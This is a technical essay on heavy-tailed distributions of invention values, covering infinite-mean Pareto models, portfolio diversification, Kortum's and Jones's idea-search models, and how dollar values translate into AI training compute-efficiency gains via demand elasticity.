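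At α = 1.5, each range adds about a third as much as the one before, and the total approaches $300,000. At α = 1, every range adds the same $230,000, so the total grows without limit. At α = 0.7, each range adds twice as much as the one before.

The integral gives the same answer. Values between the minimum m and some level H contribute

m × α/(1 − α) × [(H/m)^(1 − α) − 1]

to the mean. If α is above 1, the power of H shrinks to zero as H grows, which leaves the usual mean, m × α/(α − 1). If α is below 1, the power of H grows without limit. At α = 1 the contribution is m × ln(H/m), which also has no limit.

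### How the sample average behaves

When α is below 1, the largest value in a sample of n draws makes up so much of the total that both typically grow as n^(1/α), so the average grows as n^(1/α − 1). At α = 0.7, a sample 100 times as large typically has a total about 720 times as large and an average about seven times as large.

The following figures, for α = 0.7 and a minimum of $100,000, come from the stable distribution that such totals approach as the sample grows.

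| Inventions in the sample | Median of the largest value | Median of the total | Median of the average | Range of the average in the middle 80% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $122 million | $290 million | $2.9 million | $1.1–22 million |
| 10,000 | $87 billion | $224 billion | $22 million | $9–161 million |

The range is proportionally about as wide for 10,000 inventions as for 100. At α = 1.5, the average converges to $300,000, but slowly. Its typical error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so having 100 times as many inventions cuts the error only by a factor of 4.6.

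How much of the total comes from the single largest draw? Call that draw M. The other draws all fell below M, so by the formula above each of them averages about α/(1 − α) × m^α × M^(1 − α) when M is large. Multiplying by n and dividing by M gives α/(1 − α) × n(m/M)^α. The last part, n(m/M)^α, is n times the chance that one draw exceeds M, and it averages about 1. Adding the largest draw itself, the expected ratio of the total to the largest draw is

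1 + α/(1 − α) = 1/(1 − α).

As the number of draws grows, the expected ratio of the total value to the largest value approaches 2 at α = 0.5, 3.3 at α = 0.7 and 10 at α = 0.9. At α = 0.7, the exact expected ratio is 2.9 for 100 draws and 3.3 for 10,000, so the largest of 10,000 inventions holds, on average, at least 30 percent of the total value. Darling studied this ratio in 1952, and *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (2018) proves that, in very large samples, the contribution of the largest draw falls steadily as α rises.

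Single draws can matter a great deal even when the mean is finite. *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) shows that for any α below 2, an exceptionally large total is mostly due to one draw. If the values of a research programme's results follow such a distribution and one decade's output is unusually valuable, the most likely explanation is one extremely valuable result rather than many good ones.

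### Large portfolios remain risky

Investors usually reduce risk by backing many projects, so that good and bad results cancel out. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, warned that skewed profits make this difficult, and a later version of the paper adds that they may affect the business cycle. If a few inventions are large enough to affect a whole economy, their timing doesn't average out across companies.

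Scherer and Harhoff found that substantial variability remains even in large portfolios. They still advise governments to support many projects, because that is often the only way to be fairly confident of a notable success. They also think a technology programme should be judged by its few big successes, no matter how many of its projects fail.

Large portfolios can stay risky even when the mean is finite. If patent royalties follow a lognormal with σ = 2.28, the value that matches the share of royalties earned by Harvard's top tenth of patents, one patent's royalties have a standard deviation of 13.4 times their mean. For 100 independent patents, the standard deviation of the total is 134 percent of its expected value, and it takes about 18,000 patents to reduce this to 10 percent. For the drugs of the early 1980s (σ = 1.23), the figure for a portfolio of 100 products is 19 percent. So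 a university or company with a few hundred patents faces much the same practical problem whether the mean is infinite or finite but very hard to estimate.

Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, make a similar argument about national research budgets. If a few unpredictable innovations account for a sizeable fraction of the wealth that research creates, any assessment that covers only a few major discoveries will be unreliable. They lacked data on the returns to research, so they used film revenues as a proxy. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* earned $868 million in cinemas worldwide, almost forty times as much as the film in hundredth place, and for 1977 to 1994 the tail index α was about 1.5. Film revenues are weak evidence for the value of α in research, but the argument requires only that α be below 2, where the variance is infinite and the usual measures of risk depend on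 which years happen to be in the sample.

### When diversifying raises the chance of every outcome

Suppose an investor can own either one whole invention or 1 percent of each of 100 inventions, whose values are independent draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7 and a minimum of $100,000. The single invention has an 80 percent chance of being worth less than $1 million, compared with about 8 percent for the 100 shares combined. Diversification ordinarily reduces the chance of a low value, but here it also raises the chance of a value over $100 million, from 0.8 percent to about 3.3 percent.

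For the mixed holding to exceed a very high level x, one of the inventions usually has to be worth about 100x or more. At α = 0.7, each invention is about 25 times less likely to exceed 100x than to exceed x, because 100^0.7 is about 25. There are 100 inventions, so the mixed holding is about four times as likely as a single invention to exceed x. At α = 1.5, each invention is 1,000 times less likely to exceed 100x than to exceed x, so the mixed holding is about a tenth as likely as a single invention to exceed x.

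*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022), by Chen, Embrechts and Wang, proves that for Pareto distributions with an infinite mean, a mixed holding is at least as likely as a single draw to exceed any given level. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Ibragimov had proved the same in 2005 for positive stable distributions with an infinite mean. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes extensions to risks that don't share one distribution, which is closer to the situation of someone choosing among research projects.

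Most of this literature is about losses. An insurer that swaps one infinite-mean risk for small shares of many becomes more likely to lose more than any given amount. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) accordingly finds that it is best to hold a single asset when potential losses have an infinite mean. For profits, the same mathematics favours diversifying, and *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an investor who doesn't mind risk should then spread the money. This is compatible with Scherer and Harhoff's finding, because the diversified holding is better but still unpredictable.

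Chen and colleagues also extend the result to Pareto distributions with an upper bound, but the dominance then can't hold at every level. The mean is finite and the same for both holdings, so the mixed holding must be less likely to exceed some levels near the top.

### No invention can be worth more than the economy

The earnings from an invention seem to have an upper bound, since its owner can't earn more than there is money to pay for it. The true mean must then be finite, whatever the fitted α. Chen and Wang accept the premise but defend infinite-mean models because such models often fit the data better. They warn that imposing a bound can give varying or misleading results.

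The next table shows how the results vary. It uses the same Pareto distribution, with α = 0.7 and a minimum of $100,000, but removes all values above a ceiling and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

| Ceiling | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $269,000 | $2.6 million | $58 million | $3.5 million |
| $100 billion | $269,000 | $2.7 million | $71 million | $14 million |
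| $10 trillion | $269,000 | $2.7 million | $72 million | $58 million |
| None | $269,000 | $2.7 million | $72 million | Infinite |

Each tenfold increase in the ceiling roughly doubles the mean but hardly changes the median or the 90th percentile. With the $10 trillion ceiling, half of the mean comes from inventions worth more than $1 trillion, which are only one in 100,000. A sample of a few hundred inventions will almost certainly include none of these, so a forecaster has no data on half of the mean and has to rely on the assumed ceiling for it.

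Sample averages can be unreliable even when the mean is finite. With the $10 trillion ceiling, it would take about 4 million independent inventions to bring the standard deviation of the sample average down to 10 percent of the mean. The objection is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who has to estimate a mean from a few hundred inventions.

### Estimating a mean under a known bound

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) proposes a method for quantities with a known but very remote upper bound. Its examples include war casualties, which can't exceed the world's population, and a company's sales, which can't exceed GDP. If no observation comes near the bound, the data look like a sample from an unbounded power law, and the estimated α can be below 1 even though the mean is finite. The method has three steps.

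1. Stretch the data so that they no longer have an upper bound. With a lower bound L and an upper bound H, each value y becomes z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]. A value far below H hardly changes, but z goes to infinity as y approaches H.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched values above a threshold L*. Its chance of exceeding the threshold by more than w is (1 + w/(αs))^(−α), where s sets the scale, so it has a power-law tail with index α.
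3. Reverse the stretching and calculate the mean of the original values above the threshold.

With k = αs/H, the result of the third step is

L* + (H − L*) × e^k × k^α × Γ(1 − α, k),

where Γ(1 − α, k) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(−α) × e^(−t) from k to infinity. Taleb and Cirillo call this the shadow mean, because it isn't visible in the data. For the distribution in the table, L* is the minimum of $100,000 and αs is also $100,000. With a $10 trillion ceiling, k is 10^(−8), the gamma function is 2.98, and the shadow mean is $75 million.

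Truncation, which removes all values above the ceiling, gives $58 million. A third option, which counts every value above the ceiling as equal to it, gives $83 million. Taleb and Cirillo prefer their method because the density doesn't stop abruptly at the ceiling. With the same α and scale, as here, truncation gives a lower mean than their method. They say it gives a higher one, particularly when α is below 1, and that may happen when an analyst re-estimates α for each method.

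The choice among the three methods matters less than the choice of the ceiling, H. If H is $100 billion instead of $10 trillion, the shadow mean falls from $75 million to $19 million. The method therefore works best where H is known, as when a reinsurance contract caps the claim. For an invention, GDP is a very loose bound, and a forecaster could equally justify setting H to the total profits of the industry that would use the invention. One year's GDP isn't a strict limit either, since an invention can earn money for decades.

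### What to report instead

Chen and Wang advise analysts who can't rule out an infinite mean to use rank-based methods, such as medians and other quantiles, instead of means and variances. For a single invention, a forecaster can report the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the chance of exceeding values that matter to a decision. At α = 0.7 and a minimum of $100,000, the chance of exceeding $10 million is 4 percent. For a portfolio, the forecaster can simulate the total many times and report its quantiles.

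These quantities also change smoothly as α passes through 1. When α falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the chance of exceeding $10 million rises only from 0.95 to 1.05 percent, but the mean goes from $10.1 million to infinity. A decision based on the mean would therefore depend on a difference in α too small to detect in any realistic sample.

Averaging over the uncertainty in α doesn't solve this. If a forecaster gives even a 1 percent probability to a value of α below 1, the overall mean is infinite. It is also infinite if α is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2, because the means for values just above 1 are so large. Exceedance probabilities remain finite under either assumption, so the forecaster can average them over the possible values of α.

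Some decisions, such as how much to spend on a portfolio of projects, need an expected value in dollars. The forecaster has to choose a ceiling on value, and should state it next to the mean and show the results for ceilings ten times higher and ten times lower. If the decision changes, it depends more on the ceiling than on the data about inventions.

Another option is to average logarithms, as Daniel Bernoulli did in 1738 for the St. Petersburg lottery. In Chen and Wang's version, the lottery pays 2^n dollars with probability 2^(−n), so its expected payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. Bernoulli valued the lottery by the expected logarithm of its payoff, which is finite. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m and exponent α, the average of ln(x/m) is 1/α, which is finite for any α above zero.

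For training methods, the corresponding quantity is the average log gain. Suppose a new method needs some fraction of the old compute, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The compute-equivalent gain g is the reciprocal of that fraction, so it follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and has an infinite mean. But the median g is 2, the average log gain is 1, and a new method needs half the old compute on average.

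## Models in which ideas are drawn from a Pareto distribution

Growth economists have a reason other than data on patent values to expect the size of improvements to follow a Pareto distribution. They model research as a search in which each attempt draws an idea at random and only the best idea so far gets used. They usually write the distribution's tail index as θ rather than α.

### Keeping only the best draw

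*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) presents a model meant to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment grew sixfold. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) gives a simpler version. Each idea is a way of making some product, and its quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution. If an idea is better than every earlier idea for the same product, the researcher patents it and it replaces the old technique; otherwise it goes unused.

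Kortum points out that higher quality can also represent a lower labour requirement. If we replace labour with training compute, the ratio of the new best quality to the old best quality is the compute-equivalent gain, g.

The nth idea is equally likely to rank anywhere among the first n, so it has a 1/n chance of being the best so far. The expected number of improvements among n ideas is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58. It is 5.2 for 100 ideas, 7.5 for 1,000 and 9.8 for 10,000. The result holds for any continuous distribution of quality, heavy-tailed or not.

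### The size of each step

Suppose quality follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, so that a draw exceeds x with probability x^(−θ). All n draws fall below x with probability (1 − x^(−θ))^n. Setting this probability to one half gives a median of about (n/0.69)^(1/θ) for the best draw, which grows as n^(1/θ). At θ = 3, the median is 5.2 after 100 draws, 11 after 1,000 and 24 after 10,000.

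Now let x be the current best, and let Q be the quality of a new idea that beats it. The chance that the ratio Q/x exceeds some number y is

P(Q > xy)/P(Q > x) = (xy)^(−θ)/x^(−θ) = y^(−θ).

The ratio of each new record to the last is itself Pareto with exponent θ, whatever the current best, so proportional gains follow the same distribution early and late in the search. At θ = 3, half of all improvements raise the best by more than 26 percent, one in ten raises it more than 2.15-fold, and one in a hundred raises it more than 4.6-fold. *Innovation as a search process*, a lecture note on the model, derives the mean proportional gain as 1/(θ − 1), which is 50 percent at θ = 3.

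Because the ratio is Pareto, the log gain, ln(Q/x), is exponential with mean 1/θ. The two results are consistent, since about ln n improvements with an average log gain of 1/θ add up to (ln n)/θ, which is the logarithm of n^(1/θ).

Kortum proves that the Pareto is the only distribution for which the ratio of a new best idea to the previous best doesn't depend on how good the previous best was. He adopted it because patent numbers were flat while productivity grew at a steady percentage rate, which implied that the average patent was a constant percentage improvement. He had no measurements of individual ideas, and notes that a direct test of the assumption would require them. The case for the Pareto in this model is therefore only as strong as the case that improvements have stayed the same proportional size.

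### More research for each improvement

Let S be the number of past draws and R the number of new draws in a year. Each new draw has about a 1/S chance of success, so there are R/S improvements a year, and the logarithm of the best technique grows by

R/(θS).

If R grows at a steady rate, S eventually grows at the same rate, so R/S and productivity growth both become constant. But growth per researcher is proportional to 1/(θS), which falls as past draws accumulate. A field can therefore progress at a constant rate, in steps of constant average size, while the steps take more and more research.

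Falling growth per researcher is common in the data. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A 2017 version of the paper defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year for chips and about 5 percent a year for seed yields. The data for individual companies are poorer, but research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the sample.

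These figures agree with Kortum's model, but they don't show how large each improvement is. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement, so that a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth, and they say a more accurate title for their paper might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Research productivity would fall if each researcher found fewer improvements of the same size, or the same number of smaller ones. A forecaster needs to know which of these has happened to predict the size of the next improvement.

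### Draws from a thinner tail

If the distribution of idea quality has a thinner tail than a Pareto distribution, percentage improvements shrink as the search goes on. With an exponential distribution, for example, a draw that beats the current best does so by the same absolute amount on average, however high the best already is, so the percentage improvement falls as the best rises.

The next table gives the median gain from an improvement at three stages of a search. This gain is the median quality of successful draws divided by the current best quality.

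| Share of new draws that beat the current best | Pareto, θ = 3 | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 22% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 26% | 15% | 5% |

Improvements under the lognormal distribution are larger than under this Pareto distribution early on, and smaller later. So if the values of ideas are lognormally distributed, extrapolating from a field's early improvements will overestimate the size of its later ones.

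The best of n draws from an exponential distribution grows only as ln n. If the number of draws grows at a steady percentage rate, the best technique improves by the same absolute amount each year, so its growth rate falls towards zero. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) showed that a search model can still produce steady growth without a Pareto tail if ideas are combinations of other ideas. Before then, a Pareto tail had seemed necessary.

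Jones compares ideas to recipes. Each ingredient can be in a recipe or not, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes, and 20 make about a million. If each recipe's productivity is an independent draw from an exponential distribution, the productivity of the best one grows as ln(2^N), which is 0.69N. When the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, the best recipe also improves by 2 percent a year. With a normal distribution, growth is steady but half as fast. The argument fails for a lognormal distribution, because its tail is heavy enough that a combinatorial number of draws makes growth accelerate without limit.

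Both models can produce steady growth and falling research productivity, but they differ in the number and size of improvements. In Kortum's model, the number of improvements per year and their average size stay constant. In Jones's, improvements keep getting smaller, so the number per year has to grow exponentially to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

Jones tests this with counts of patents and papers. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, the pattern Kortum wanted to explain. But in 2019 they received 186,000 of the 390,000 patents the US patent office granted. Between 1950 and 1990, before the largest legal changes could have had much effect, patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes. The number of academic publications has grown by 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year since 1970. Jones also uses a count of breakthrough patents, which Kelly,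 Papanikolaou and colleagues identified by comparing each patent's text with that of earlier and later patents. Their number increased more than 20-fold over the twentieth century.

Jones concludes that the evidence favours thin tails, though he says none of the measures is perfect. I think the counts support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. Breakthrough patents were fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, as Kortum's model requires, but then rose about eightfold by 2002. Kortum's model also assumes a fixed number of products. If researchers try to improve a growing number of products, total patents rise even when the improvements to each product stay the same size. Patent counts are also only an indirect measure of how large an improvement each patent represents.

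### Possible ideas, improvements and dollar values

The distribution of ideas is easy to confuse with the distribution of improvements or of dollar values. In Kortum's model, the distribution of ideas covers every draw, and nearly all draws fail to beat the best so far. After 1,000 draws, a new one has about a 0.1 percent chance of being an improvement. At θ = 3, one improvement in eight is at least a doubling (g ≥ 2), so the chance that a new draw is at least a doubling is about one in 8,000. Someone assessing an untried idea has to include the chance of failure, but can leave it out for a method that researchers have already shown to beat the previous best.

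The distribution of successful improvements describes only the ratios between successive records. If possible ideas follow a Pareto distribution, these ratios follow one with the same exponent, but in general the two distributions have different shapes. A forecaster who believes that ideas are lognormal can't use the fitted σ as the spread of log gains, because the gains also depend on how far the search has gone.

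Dollar values are less directly related to the distribution of ideas. Scherer fitted a Pareto distribution to the private values of patents in 1965, but Kortum notes that his result concerns social values. In Kortum's model, the owner of the best technique competes with the previous best, so the size of the improvement limits the markup. If the improvement ratio is y, profit is 1 − 1/y of sales. At θ = 3, the median improvement earns 21 percent of sales and the 99th percentile earns 78 percent, which is less than four times as much. A technique further ahead of the others also earns profits for longer before a better one replaces it, though discounting limits how much this adds.

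By comparison, the 99th percentile was 36 to 44 times the median in the renewal and share-price estimates. Kortum's model assumes that every product has equal sales, so it leaves out the differences in market size that probably account for much of that gap. A tail index for dollar values is therefore not an estimate of θ, and anyone using one to predict compute-equivalent gains would first have to convert it.

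### Do the draws behave as the model assumes?

By the 1/n rule, the number of records in n independent draws from a fixed distribution grows as ln n, whatever the distribution's shape. Yin and Wang tested this in their nine domains, and in all of them the number of records grew faster than ln n but more slowly than in proportion to n. Independent draws also imply that the time since the last record doesn't help predict the time until the next. In the data, however, long waits tended to follow long waits, and records came in bursts.

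Yin and Wang therefore list Kortum's model among those that fail. Their evidence for AI is thinner than the size of their study suggests. They had 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks, or about 27 per task, and 27 independent draws would produce only 3.9 records on average. The algorithms also came from a database of published results, and researchers seldom publish methods that perform badly, which alone would make records look more frequent. But Yin and Wang found the same pattern in data-science contests on the website Kaggle, where the data included failures and each contest had about 2,800 submissions.

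Their own model divides attempts into two kinds. A radical attempt redraws every component of a solution. An incremental attempt starts from the current best solution and redraws one component until it improves, then moves to the next. In this model the number of records grows roughly as n/ln n, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts multiplies the number of records by about 7.5. If the draws were independent, the number would rise only from about 7.5 to 9.8. Incremental attempts require access to the best solution, and in one series of programming contests, records were about 2.3 times as frequent when competitors could see each other's entries.

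If training methods improve this way, their gains could be a mixture of many small refinements and a few large resets, which a single Pareto distribution might fit badly. But Yin and Wang assume that radical attempts vary more than refinements, and they don't test that assumption against the sizes of the steps.

Timing can also depart from the 1/n rule when the distribution improves. The 1994 model excludes this, but in the 1997 article, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, past research raises the quality of the ideas later researchers draw. The effect can't be too strong, or patents per researcher would not have fallen. *Innovation as a search process* works through an extreme case in which the minimum quality rises in proportion to the current best. If the minimum is always half the current best and θ is 3, one draw in eight beats the current best however advanced the field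 is, and a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth.

In this example, the ratio of each record to the last is still Pareto with exponent 3, because raising the minimum of a Pareto rescales it without changing θ. The record-ratio result can therefore hold even where the 1/n rule fails. It no longer holds if θ changes, for instance because researchers exhaust one approach and turn to another with a different tail. Lu and colleagues model the number of active ideas in computer science as growing along an S-shaped curve and then decaying after a saturation point. They count a noun as an idea if enough papers use it, so their curve reflects turnover in what researchers work on and doesn't measure how much each idea improves performance.

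Related attempts cause a different problem, because ten versions of one optimiser with slightly different settings are closer to one draw than to ten. A new version that beats the others will usually beat them by very little, so a list of records may contain more small improvements than a Pareto distribution predicts, even if the underlying ideas follow one. Jones expects his results to hold if the correlation between similar recipes declines quickly, but he leaves the question to later work.

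The assumption that an idea has one fixed quality also fails when the size of an improvement depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured efficiency gain in language models may come from growing compute budgets. As budgets grow, the best technique's advantage can increase without a new draw from the distribution, and an idea that performed worse than another at a small scale might perform better at a larger one.

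### Applying the model to AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study whether AI systems could speed up their own development. They use a standard equation for the output of research instead of explicit draws. They define the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which equals 1/θ in Kortum's model on a steady path. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1, and θ would also be 1.

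If this described single improvements, half of them would at least double efficiency, and the mean gain would be infinite. Progress would also be very uneven. When the total number of draws triples in a year, the best draw at the start of the year has a one-in-three chance of still being the best at the end. About a third of years would therefore bring no improvement, whereas Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate as smooth and steady.

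The likely explanation is that training efficiency is the product of many separate searches, such as those for better optimisers, architectures and data. If m searches run side by side, each with exponent θ and with effort growing at the same rate, their log gains add and the return to research becomes m/θ. The same growth rate can therefore come from very different distributions of step sizes. A return of 1 could come from one search with θ = 1 and about one improvement a year, or from 20 searches with θ = 20 and about 22 improvements a year, with an average log gain of 0.05, or roughly 5 percent each.

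The same problem is clearer for chips, whose density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 6.8 percent, a ratio of 5.1. If this progress came from a single search, θ would be 0.19 and the median improvement would multiply density about 35-fold. Density doubled every two years, so it didn't improve in steps of that size. By contrast, Kortum reports that econometric estimates of how productivity responds to the stock of research are generally below 0.1, which implies a θ above 10. When he used such values, industrial research accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth.

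Even the ratio for AI is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, a single search would need a θ of 2.7 to produce the lowest estimate and 0.5 to produce the highest. Effort may also be growing faster now. They cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running AI models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months.

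Automated research could greatly increase the number of draws. *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) applies Jones's theorem and suggests, as a hypothetical, that AI might lower the cost of producing and evaluating ideas so far that draws grow faster than exponentially. In Kortum's model, ten times as many draws in one search would add about 2.3 improvements, each as large on average as those before it. With exponential or lognormal draws, the additional improvements would be smaller than the earlier ones. Distinguishing these cases requires data on the size of each successive improvement. The NanoGPT contest provides such data, but national growth statistics don't.

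## Converting dollar values into compute-efficiency gains

Patent data give the dollar values of inventions, but the forecast concerns g, the compute-equivalent gain. To convert dollars into g, a forecaster has to know how much people spend on whatever the invention makes cheaper, and how much more of it they buy when its price falls.

### If output stays the same

Suppose AI developers spend S on training and want the same models as before. An improvement with gain g cuts the bill to S/g, so it saves

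S(1 − 1/g).

If S is $10 billion, a 1.2-fold gain saves $1.7 billion, a twofold gain saves $5 billion and a tenfold gain saves $9 billion. No improvement can save more than $10 billion. The log gain of the tenfold improvement is almost 13 times that of the 1.2-fold one, but it saves only 5.4 times as much. For small gains, the saving is close to S times the log gain.

The cap on savings removes even a very heavy tail. In the earlier example where g had a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean, the savings would be spread evenly between zero and S, and the top tenth of improvements would account for only 19 percent of the value.

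To convert a dollar value V back to a gain g, we can rearrange the formula to g = 1/(1 − V/S), where V and S cover the same period. An invention that saves $50 million has a gain of 1.05 if users were spending $1 billion, and a gain of 6 if they were spending $60 million. The estimate becomes very sensitive to errors as V approaches S. If S is $10 billion, raising V from $9 billion to $9.5 billion doubles the gain from 10 to 20.

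### If users buy more when the price falls

Developers may respond to cheaper training by training larger models, and businesses may respond to cheaper AI by using more of it. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. (Many papers report it as a negative number.)

Suppose ε is constant and competition passes the whole gain on to buyers, so the price of a given amount of useful computation falls from p to p/g. At any price q in between, buyers want (q/p)^(−ε) times as much as they bought originally. Adding up this demand over all the prices from p/g to p gives the buyers' surplus, which is the amount by which they are better off:

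S(g^(ε−1) − 1)/(ε − 1).

When ε = 0, the surplus equals the fixed-output saving. As ε approaches 1, the surplus approaches S × ln g, which is spending times the natural log of the gain. The next table shows the surplus in billions of dollars when S is $10 billion.

| Elasticity | g = 1.2 | g = 2 | g = 10 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 14 | 18 |
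| 1 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 23 | 46 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 43 | 180 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 90 | 990 |

If the elasticity is below 1, the surplus still has a ceiling of S/(1 − ε), which is $20 billion at ε = 0.5. If the elasticity is 1, buyers spend the same total at any price, as a laboratory with a fixed training budget does. If it is above 1, they spend more after each improvement and the surplus has no ceiling.

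The elasticity has little effect on the value of a 1.2-fold gain, but it changes the value of a hundredfold gain by a factor of 100. Few markets are likely to keep the same elasticity while the price falls by 99 percent, so the table's last column is the least reliable.

### How elastic is the demand for AI?

The best recent estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay by the token (a word or piece of a word) for access to many companies' language models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares providers that sell the same open-source model at different prices, which holds model quality constant. Its preferred estimate of the elasticity is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. A simpler version that ignores differences between models gives 0.55, but it understates the response to price because high-quality models tend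 to have both high prices and many users.

The 95 percent interval around 1.11 is about 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity could be above or below 1. The estimate also includes customers switching between providers. If one provider cuts its price and takes customers from another, its sales rise but total use may not. Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, and that OpenRouter's software for choosing providers may explain some of the response they measured.

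In a student paper, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) groups each company's models into three tiers and estimates an average elasticity of 0.78 for these groups, or 1.10 if he assumes a smaller total market. His main model also implies that if every price on OpenRouter fell by 1 percent, total use would rise by only about 0.1 percent. This is his price coefficient (0.211) times the share of the market that he assumes lies outside the observed products (one half). The result depends on that assumption, but it shows that a market's elasticity can be far lower than that of the products in it.

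A large discount gave higher elasticities. OpenRouter discounted two OpenAI models for 19 days in the summer of 2026. For most of that time, GPT-5.6 Terra cost 60 percent less than before and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna cost 90 percent less. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Dividing the logarithm of each increase by the logarithm of the factor by which the price fell (2.5 for Terra, 10 for Luna) gives elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

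These are also elasticities for single products, because about three-quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies' models. Both models were less than three weeks old when the discount began, so their use was probably growing anyway. Their average daily use was 38 percent higher in the six days after the discount ended than during it.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall but finds some evidence that people used very cheap models for far more tasks. Demand can respond more over several years, as companies find new uses for a cheaper service. Demirer and colleagues don't rule out an elasticity above 1 over that period.

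We can't tell from trends in prices and spending whether the elasticity of demand is above or below 1. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg 2026) describes spending that rose as prices fell, which looks like an elasticity above 1. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg 2026) reports that American businesses paid 41 percent less per token than in March and that the heaviest spenders cut their spending per employee by almost 10 percent in August, which looks like an elasticity below 1. But demand changes for many reasons other than price. In Lisk's data, weekly use tripled in half a year while the posted prices of individual models barely changed.

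An elasticity below 1 seems the better assumption for a quick response across the whole market, but a forecaster looking several years ahead should also try values above 1. All these estimates are for the use of finished models. A developer deciding how large a model to train might respond quite differently to a fall in training costs.

### Why the dollar tail doesn't reveal the tail of gains

The value of an improvement is S, the spending it affects, times the surplus per dollar of that spending, which depends on g.

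Suppose S and g vary independently and both have power-law tails, with indices α_S and α_g. If ε is above 1, the surplus per dollar grows as g^(ε−1) when g is large. The chance that g^(ε−1) exceeds x is the chance that g exceeds x^(1/(ε−1)), which falls as x^(−α_g/(ε−1)). So the surplus per dollar has a tail index of α_g/(ε−1).

Breiman's lemma then gives the tail of the product. As *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) states it, if R has a power-law tail with index α, and Z is independent of R and has a finite moment of some order above α, then R × Z also has a tail index of α. The reason is that an extreme product almost always requires an extreme value of the heavier-tailed factor, while the other factor only multiplies the probability by a constant. The tail index of dollar value is therefore

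the smaller of α_S and α_g/(ε − 1).

If the two indices are equal, the lemma's condition can fail, but a related theorem in *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) shows that the product keeps the same index. If ε is below 1, the surplus per dollar is bounded, and if ε is exactly 1, it equals the log gain, which has an exponential tail. In both cases, the tail index of value is α_S, however heavy the tail of g.

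If the elasticity is 1.5, two very different fields could produce a dollar tail index of 0.7, which is typical of the estimates for royalties.

| | Spending varies widely | Every invention affects the same spending |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index of spending | 0.7 | No tail |
| Tail index of g | 10 | 0.35 |
| Tail index of dollar value | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Median g | 1.07 | 7.2 |
| Chance that g is at least 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 45% |

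The tail index of the dollar values does not distinguish the two fields, even though the expected compute saving from the next improvement is about 7 percent in one and 86 percent in the other.

In the field where spending varies, even the most valuable inventions have ordinary gains. If the smallest market is $1 million, the average log gain is 0.10 among all inventions and 0.17 among those worth more than $10 million. The average is still 0.17 among those worth more than $1 billion, because inventions reach that value by applying to larger markets.

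The tail index of dollar value can't exceed α_g/(ε − 1), so α_g must be at least (ε − 1) times that index. If the dollar index is 0.7 and ε = 1.5, α_g must be at least 0.35, which still allows almost any distribution of gains. At ε = 1.11 the minimum is 0.077, but if α_g were that low, the median improvement would cut compute about 8,000-fold, which is implausible. So if the elasticity is close to 1, a dollar index of 0.7 must come mostly from market size or some other source of variation.

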